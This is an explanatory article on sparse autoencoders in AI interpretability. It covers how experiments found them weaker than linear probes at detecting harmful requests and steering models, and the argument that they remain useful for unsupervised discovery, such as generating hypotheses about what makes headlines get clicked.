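# Repurposing a Failed Alignment Method as a Reply to Its Refutation

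## What it means to repurpose a refuted method

In AI alignment research, repurposing a method means using all or part of it for something other than its headline aim, the main job for which its developers proposed and promoted it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and many of its methods try to find out what goes on inside a language model, or to change it. When a method does badly in tests of its headline aim, its proponents sometimes reply that it is still valuable for a different job. That reply can be a real discovery about what the method is good for, or a way of saving its reputation. Refutations in this field usually come from a series of experiments rather than a proof. In those experiments, the method, in the forms tried so far, does its job worse than something simpler.

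One much-discussed example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests. They cut back their SAE research but kept the tool for debugging. Peng, Movva and colleagues later gave the clearest version of the reply in *Position* (2026). They accept that SAEs may do worse than simple methods when the user names the concept in advance, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" But they argue that SAEs are especially good for finding concepts nobody has specified, for instance when a researcher asks what makes readers click on a headline. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it is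 relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Other replies to a bad result keep the method's original purpose. A proponent can narrow the claim and say that the method works for fewer models or concepts than advertised. A proponent can also dispute the test. Sam Marks of Anthropic, for example, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have led to classifiers that generalise much better, so DeepMind's experiment was a poor measure of the SAEs themselves. Or a proponent can promise a better version. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that some future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones are not.

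Critics also allow for repurposing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a largely negative result but added that they could not discount the usefulness of SAEs on other tasks. This is some evidence against reading every such reply as a defence of reputation, but it is not strong, because critics can have a stake too. Smith and colleagues, for example, wrote that they had invested a lot of their own energy in SAEs.

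### The usefulness claim and the discount claim

The reply combines the claim that the method works at the new job (the usefulness claim) with the claim that the negative result therefore matters less (the discount claim). Experiments on the new job can settle the usefulness claim, but the discount claim is a judgement that also needs premises about how much the method's main aim mattered and how much of the effort put into the method depended on that aim.

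Suppose a drug fails against heart disease but later turns out to cure a skin condition. The discovery helps people with the skin condition, but heart patients are no better off, and whoever paid for a heart drug still does not have one.

DeepMind's team accepts the usefulness claim for SAEs but rejects the discount claim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning that they can find things nobody had thought to look for. The team still stood by its decision to give SAE research a lower priority, because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in it. This follows from a premise in the March post, where Smith and colleagues thought the large investment had made most sense when there was hope that SAEs would transform everything else researchers want from interpretability,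 the study of what models compute internally. Success at unsupervised discovery does not restore that broader hope.

A failure is also evidence about the theory behind a method. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team recalled the early hopes that SAEs would find "unknown unknowns" (things about a model that nobody anticipated), represent them crisply, and ideally break the model's activity down completely. On this account, finding unknown unknowns remains promising, but it is a weaker claim alone. An SAE can help with discovery even if its units are only rough clusters of activity and not the concepts the model really uses, so success at discovery does not justify the stronger hopes.

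The discount claim does hold for some people, because someone who never held the headline aim loses less when it fails. Marks wrote that he had always treated SAEs as a tool for fancy clustering, with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. He granted that people who had wanted an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model probably needed to revise their views a lot.

The claim also holds in a limited form, because a method's failure at its main aim need not count against its new use. Peng and colleagues explain that every gap in an SAE produces wrong answers when it is used as a detector. By contrast, a researcher who uses it to suggest concepts can check each suggestion directly against the texts and then no longer needs the SAE, so a faulty unit leads to only one wasted hypothesis. This is a good reason to try SAEs for discovery, but it does not make the original use less important.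 Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who thinks the most important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, involve known concepts would not conclude that SAE research deserves more attention.

### Activations, probes and baselines

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and much of interpretability relies on the finding that some directions in this space correspond to recognisable concepts.

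A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from a model's activations. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, labels them, runs them through the model and records the activations *x*. The researcher then trains weights *w* and an offset *a* so that the score *w·x* + *a* is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. For a whole text, the simplest version averages *w·x* over all the tokens. The concept is classified as present if the score passes a chosen threshold.

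Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed while doing its ordinary work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, which are more elaborate than linear ones, performed about as well as a language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, its main language model. However, probes that the team trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones, and the improved designs did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

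A baseline is a simpler or less compute-intensive method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. The usual baselines for detecting a known concept are a linear probe and a prompt asking a language model whether the concept is present. Without a baseline, a good score may only mean that the task was easy.

### Contrast pairs, and tools with and without access to the model's internals

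A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in a chosen respect, such as the same question answered "Yes" and then "No". The researcher runs both through the model and subtracts one activation from the other. What the inputs share, such as the topic and wording of the question, should largely cancel, so the difference should mostly reflect the chosen respect.

Researchers can use the difference as a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built theirs from the layer 40 activations at the last token of each prompt in a pair, and added the result at every token position while the model was answering. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a direction for truth without labels, also starts from contrast pairs, but it requires opposite answers to get complementary probabilities. The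 pair and the requirement are separate parts, and one can be useful without the other.

*AuditBench* tests alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues sort the auditor's tools by the access they need. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs. In prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Another black-box tool has the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant. White-box tools, such as SAEs, steering vectors and probes, read or change the model's internals.

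A white-box method repurposed for a new task may have to compete with black-box methods. A participant in the thread with Marks thought SAEs could still help generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but was unsure whether they did so better than techniques that need only limited access to the model or that don't need extensive setup.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at any moment. If the hypothesis is right, each activation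 is approximately a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers use an SAE to try to recover that list without specifying its contents in advance.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The units between them are its latents, each of which ideally stands for one concept. There are usually more latents than numbers in the activation: Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the standard design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out as their starting point, the encoder turns an activation *x* into latent values *z*:

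*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

It subtracts an offset *b*, multiplies by a matrix *E* that has one row for each latent, and adds a second offset *c*. The function ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the latents' values.

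Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty. It adds up the sizes of all the latent values and multiplies the total by *λ*, a number the researcher chooses. A larger *λ* pushes more latents to zero.

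Another design drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents, setting the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this design for image data, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models under the name TopK.

This small example illustrates both designs with a three-number activation, *x* = (2, 1, 0.2), from a token in a French court ruling, and a dictionary of six latents with invented labels. To keep the arithmetic short, both offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Each latent's score is then the dot product of its direction with *x*.

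| Latent | Direction | Score | Value when *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Legal language | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Dates | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4. Cooking | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5. Computer code | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.04 | 0 |
| 6. Sport | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.44 | 0 |

Two latents stay active. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which differs from the original only in the last number. The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the whole loss under TopK.

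With the sparsity penalty and *λ* = 0.2, the same two values would give a total of 0.04 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.64. Lowering them to 1.9 and 0.9 raises the reconstruction error to 0.06 but reduces the penalty to 0.56, for a total of 0.62. So the penalty pushes the values slightly too low. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for preferring TopK.

A linear probe for French could also find the direction (1, 0, 0) in this example, but only after someone had thought of French and labelled examples of it. The SAE needs no labels, but its reconstruction has lost the 0.2. If the concept a researcher cares about lies along that third number, a probe can still detect it in the original activation but not in the reconstruction. Peng and colleagues suggest this loss of information as a reason SAEs do worse than probes at detecting known concepts.

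Real latents have no names. To label one, researchers commonly show a language model some texts that strongly activate the latent and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then have a model mark other texts for the proposed concept, and measure how well the marks agree with the latent's values.

A low loss also does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give each activation its own latent, and so rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent while revealing no structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71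 percent of the variation in the data.

### Four questions for every case

The date of a proposal matters because a use that researchers suggested before the refutation was a prediction, while one they suggest afterwards may be whatever was left when other uses had failed. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this danger, writing that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail" and warning that one success does not mean a method will work in less cherry-picked cases. Some uses of SAEs were proposed at the time of the method's first successes, when Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing the network's behaviour among the things a good decomposition would allow.

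It also matters which component produced a success, since a contrast pair may deserve credit that goes to the procedure around it. As for rivals, Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with the simplest methods, and designing new ones only once those have failed. The team also wants each test task to track a goal that matters in its own right, because a method can win a comparison on a job that nobody needs done. Each case therefore faces the same questions:

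1. Was the new use proposed before the refutation?
2. Which part of the method does the work?
3. Does it beat the best simple alternative?
4. Does anyone need the new job done?

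## How sparse autoencoders fell short of their original aims

The boldest hope for SAEs was that they would decompose a model's activations completely and crisply. The dictionary would contain every concept the model represents, and each latent would stand for exactly one of them, so a person could read off what the model was representing at any moment. Marks links this hope to "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on such a decomposition. With a full list of the concepts a model represents, a researcher could in principle check that none of them is dangerous.

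Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts, so nobody can check directly how close an SAE comes to finding them. In early 2025 several groups ran indirect tests. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve such ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that simpler methods do not. They looked for a task that would favour SAEs, provided it had a measurable outcome and other people cared about it.

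### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn cues that just happen to separate harmful from harmless texts in the training data. The researchers expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A classifier limited to a few latents would then have less opportunity to learn accidental cues and should do better on unfamiliar data.

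For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including two new jailbreaks and new harmless framings, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models.

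The team scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

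The researchers then checked whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The originals had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chatbot conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had discarded some relevant information.

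There are several possible reasons for the failure. The SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, in which case better ones could help. Harmful intent may also be too fuzzy to break down into a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. Or the accidental cues may have had latents of their own, so that limiting a classifier to a few latents did not favor the right ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that a mix of these was responsible, and they found the result disheartening but not enough on its own to change their research plans.

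### A broader set of classification tasks

Results from a single task can mislead, but Kantamneni and colleagues had released a much broader comparison in February 2025. It covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some of them hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, that used the raw activations.

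If researchers try many SAEs and pick the winner by its test score, some SAE will often win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method using one set of held-out data and then measured it on another, as a practitioner would. They did this first with the five ordinary methods, then again with the SAE classifiers added. The change in the final score measures how much it helps a practitioner to have SAEs as an option.

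With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this because an SAE loses information. They thought SAEs might still help where a linear probe has trouble, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

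The researchers also changed the test data on eight tasks, and the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than the linear probe. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent represented the English phrase, but the task required the concept of a living room.

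The two studies are not fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, which relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Meta's Llama 3.1 with SAEs from a different group. Smith and colleagues also cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that linear probes beat SAE classifiers at detecting deceptive behaviour.

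### Second uses that simple methods could match

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find problems in datasets and to detect properties spread over many tokens. Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic had suggested in October 2024, before the negative results, that SAEs might help with both. Each use looked promising until Kantamneni's team built a better baseline.

One test concerned accidental cues in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A single latent separated them with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so examining the probe this way could have revealed the same flaw.

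The second test used CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to contradict the labels on sentences that really were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from the original label in 25% of cases. A linear probe also picked out wrongly labelled sentences, so the SAE was not necessary to find them. On those sentences alone, however, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, possibly because a classifier with one latent has little capacity to fit the errors in its training labels.

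The third use concerned information spread over a whole text. Until then, the team's classifiers had read only the last token, and SAE classifiers had beaten the baselines on just 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading one token. The team then built a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

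score = Σₜ *aₜ*(*v·xₜ*), where the weights *aₜ* are the softmax of *q·xₜ*

Here *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*. The vector *q* determines how much each token counts, *v* determines what the probe detects, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from an unequal comparison.

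The DeepMind team also used an SAE to find a flaw in its own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the formatting before running the main comparison. This correction helped the linear probe too, so the published scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have caught the problem with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data, but they thought the method from Kantamneni's team would probably have worked.

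In a post about their paper, Kantamneni and Engels still called this kind of work the best current case for SAEs. Existing tools made it considerably easier to inspect latents than to get the same insight from a probe. They expected their baseline to miss some flaws, such as when the accidental cue was only the second or third most relevant latent. They suggested that a benchmark with many such problems and little time might favour SAEs. That would be a real advantage, but much less than a complete account of a model.

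### Steering

Researchers also hoped that latents would let people control a model as well as read it. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, and reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. They generated the benchmark's texts by having a language model answer some instructions normally and work a given concept into its answers to others, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition.

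A common way to steer with an SAE is to set one latent to a chosen value *α*, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. If the latent's original value was *z* and its decoder direction is *d*, the activation changes from *x* to *x* + (*α* − *z*)*d*. The method therefore only adds a multiple of one direction.

In *AxBench*, another language model grades each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept naturally. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept if the text becomes unreadable. Simply prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than SAE steering, and also beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small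 set of extra weights.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes how much of this failure is due to the SAEs. *AxBench* used latent labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents with the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports post, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark.

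SAE steering still fell short of prompting, and the comparison with LoRA is imperfect because the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the grade for including the concept, the gap between SAE steering and prompting had mostly closed, which suggests that bad labels had held the SAEs back. However, their method needs labelled data, and SAEs had appealed to researchers partly because they didn't need any. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in a product. They see more promise in research, where a successful intervention can confirm that a latent's label is correct.

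### Recovering concepts that researchers already know

None of these tasks directly tests whether an SAE finds the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 study by using artificial data, for which they knew the right answer in advance. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents, one for each direction, and set the sparsity to match the number of directions in each activation. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means identical.

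In the simplest version, every direction was equally common. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of examples, recovered 3 out of 3,200. In the more realistic version, which had a few common directions and many rare ones, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four found almost exclusively the most common directions. This is a problem for completeness and also a concern for discovery, since an unforeseen problem in a model may well involve something rare. However, the artificial directions occur independently, unlike a real model's concepts.

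The second half of the study used real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions they had picked at random and then either frozen or allowed to move only slightly. These are some of the results for BatchTopK at one layer:

| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly random directions | Frozen random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
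| Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The classifier would score 0.50 by guessing. In the editing test, the researchers transfer latent values from one city to another, say from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The nearly random version also scored 0.88 on an automatic test of whether a latent's label predicts when the latent activates, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

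The paper describes the random versions as matching trained SAEs, which is a little generous because its headline figures use the best random version for each measure. No single version in the table matches trained SAEs on all three measures. The "nearly random" restriction is also loose. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction of length 1 can still have a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to it (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). With a stricter limit of 0.95, the classifier's accuracy was 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current measures, not as a verdict on SAEs. Still, the findings show that sensible-looking labels and decent scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

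### The exchange under DeepMind's post

The argument that SAEs remain valuable for discovery took shape well before that study, in the discussion of DeepMind's post in March 2025. In an exchange on X that Marks copied to the comments, Nanda, one of the post's authors, called finding unknown unknowns a weaker claim on its own. He added that the team had tested the other early hopes. On this account, discovery was part of the original vision, and the experiments neither supported nor refuted it.

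Marks thought the experiments really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so he objected that even a perfect SAE might not have helped. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage. Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is a practical one, they should still be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is such a task. He would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent was not a true concept.

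A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested telling these possibilities apart by predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The commenter's reasoning was that a model may represent harm slightly differently from the researchers' labels. A linear probe learns the researchers' version, whereas an SAE might find the model's, which should matter more when predicting the model's behavior.

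Nanda also stressed that his change of mind rested on more than this one experiment. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and the method's technical problems were accumulating. Latents missed some concepts and often failed to respond to examples of the concepts they did cover. The few successes seemed to him niche, contrived or cases of discovery. In one niche success, SAEs did better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Nanda leaned towards keeping discovery as the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides. His co-author Arthur Conmy was more sceptical and thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment.

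Another participant, apparently also from the DeepMind team, proposed treating SAEs as an unsupervised technique like clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Such techniques can give a quick first impression of a model or dataset, but their results are inconsistent, with odd omissions and boundaries that a person has to correct. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably do better. Peng and colleagues later based their defence of SAEs on much the same distinction between initial exploration and work guided by a hypothesis.

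Marks agreed with most of this and said he had long treated SAEs this way, which the record supports. In April 2024, almost a year before DeepMind's post, he described a core thesis of his research: even a poor understanding of a model might be enough for safety applications. His lower expectations were therefore not a response to the negative results.

He disagreed about where the value lies, attributing only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thought most of it would come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part that matters. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects the human to believe, and it could be hard to collect examples that distinguish the two.

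Marks's own evidence came from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. Marks and his co-authors removed the shortcut without labelled data on gender, by looking through the latents and switching off those related to it. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this showed the task was easier than he had thought, and it lowered his confidence that the method would work on harder ones, but he maintained that few other techniques could attempt the general problem. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice. Shah did not expect it to if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

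The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. One commenter argued that the negative results mattered less for what are arguably the main uses of SAEs, where researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. A respondent agreed that this held for anyone who had only ever wanted discovery, but added that SAEs were now substantially less useful for practical tasks. The respondent wanted researchers to find practical tasks that good discovery makes possible and use those to gather evidence.

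## Sparse autoencoders for generating hypotheses from text

A month before DeepMind's post, Movva, Peng and colleagues had already applied SAEs to a practical task of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (February 2025). Their method, HypotheSAEs, suggests which features of a text predict an outcome, such as the clicks on a headline or the stars in a restaurant review. It produces plain-language statements that a researcher can then test on new texts.

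These SAEs take text embeddings as input, whereas the ones in DeepMind's experiments took a chatbot's activations at each token. A text embedding is a single vector that represents the meaning of a whole text, so the SAE's latents describe whole headlines or reviews. In 2024, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reported that SAEs trained on embeddings got higher interpretability scores than SAEs trained on a language model's activations.

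### One hypothesis from start to finish

One of the datasets comes from Upworthy, a website known for its attention-grabbing headlines. Upworthy often tested several headlines for the same article by showing them to randomly chosen visitors and counting the clicks. Movva and colleagues took 14,128 of these tests from a public dataset, the Upworthy Research Archive. They paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test and shuffled their order. The task was to predict which headline had the higher click rate. They used about 8,800 pairs to find hypotheses, 1,000 to choose settings and 4,400 for the final test. No headline appeared in both the training and the test data.

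The team used an OpenAI model to turn each headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They then trained two small TopK SAEs on the training headlines. One had 256 latents with 8 active at a time, and the other had 32 latents with 4 active. The smaller SAE tends to learn broad concepts and the larger one more specific concepts. The team did not use click data at this stage. One of the 288 latents activated on headlines about people being surprised, though the team had not yet named it.

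To find out which latents matter for clicks, the team subtracted the latent values of headline B from those of headline A, giving a difference Δ*z* for each pair. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts a win for A when *β*·Δ*z* is high, where *β* contains one coefficient for each latent. The regression minimises

prediction error + *λ*‖*β*‖₁

This penalty, the same kind as in the standard SAE, pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero. The researchers adjusted *λ* until 20 latents had nonzero coefficients. The latent for surprise was one of them.

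Next, the team gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 10 headlines that activated the latent strongly and 10 that activated it weakly, and had it describe a concept that was present in the first group and absent from the second. They did this three times with different samples. They then used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, to check 200 headlines against each description, and kept the description that best matched the latent, which was "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared".

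The description chosen for a latent can determine whether the resulting hypothesis is predictive. For one latent in a dataset of restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. The worst, a vague one about the restaurant responding to a complaint, explained 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

Finally, GPT-4o-mini marked whether each held-out headline contained the concept, without using the SAE. Headlines that mentioned surprise won about 16 percentage points more often than those that did not. The concept alone had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, but all 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69. The team also put all 20 into one regression, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Fifteen were significant, including the one about surprise.

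Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, a difference in clicks comes from the headlines rather than from who saw them. But two headlines for the same article can differ in many ways, and the regression controls only for the other 19 hypotheses. Adding shock to a headline therefore might not by itself bring more clicks. Testing this would require a new experiment with matched headlines.

### Why a description can stand in for a latent

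The method selects latents but tests descriptions, so it works only if the two roughly agree. Movva and colleagues proved a bound on how much can go wrong. Let *Z* be 1 when the latent is active and *C* be 1 when the concept in the description is present. For an outcome *Y* between 0 and 1, the separation of *Z* is

*S*(*Z*) = |E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]|

This is the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. The separation of *C* has the same form. The bound is

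|*S*(*C*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − *r*) / *q*

Here *r* measures agreement between the latent and the concept. It is the share of texts with the concept that activate the latent or the share of texts activating the latent that have the concept, whichever is smaller. The number *q* is the share of all texts that lack the concept or the share that don't activate the latent, whichever is smaller. It is usually close to 1 because most concepts are rare.

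Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20 and *q* is 0.9. If *r* is 0.95, the bound is about 0.06, so the description has a separation of at least about 0.14. If *r* is 0.84, roughly the average quality of the team's descriptions, the guaranteed separation falls to about 0.02. The theorem explains why the procedure makes sense, but it guarantees very little at realistic quality, so the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from the test on new texts.

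The researchers also measured where the method loses predictive information. On the headlines, the largest loss came from the SAE. A classifier using all 288 latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one using the original embeddings, and larger SAEs did not help, possibly because there were too few headlines to train them. On the restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from turning latents into descriptions. On a third dataset, of speeches in the US Congress, the only loss came from keeping just 20 of the 4,096 latents.

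### Results against other methods

Movva and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover answers they already knew. They took Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had sorted by topic, and gave each text an outcome of 1 if it belonged to one of the most common topics. The method had to identify those topics. HypotheSAEs beat three rival methods in eight of nine comparisons. In the simplest Wikipedia test, it recovered two of five topics exactly and came close on the others. For example, it proposed New York State routes when the topic was roads across the northeastern United States.

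The three rivals represent different approaches. BERTopic is a topic model, which groups texts into clusters by their embeddings. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples and asks it directly for hypotheses. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's neurons. On each real dataset, every method proposed 20 hypotheses. These are the numbers that were significant on held-out data:

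| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Congressional speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The methods differ much less in how well their full sets of hypotheses predict the outcome. On the headlines, HypotheSAEs had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam, 0.65 for HypoGeniC and 0.62 for BERTopic. HypoGeniC predicted the restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, although some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, more or less restate the rating.

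HypotheSAEs was also much faster and cheaper than the methods that rely heavily on language models. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70. BERTopic cost less than HypotheSAEs, at $0.19. A version of HypotheSAEs that accepts the first description of each latent cost $0.15 and did almost as well as the full method.

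The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* added an experiment the conference's reviewers had asked for. The team replaced the SAE but kept the rest of the procedure. They tried selecting 20 numbers directly from the embedding, selecting 20 numbers after compressing the embedding with principal component analysis (PCA), and training a small network with 20 neurons to predict the outcome.

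| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses out of 60 | Average predictiveness | Average match between description and feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding | 30 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Embedding after PCA | 23 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
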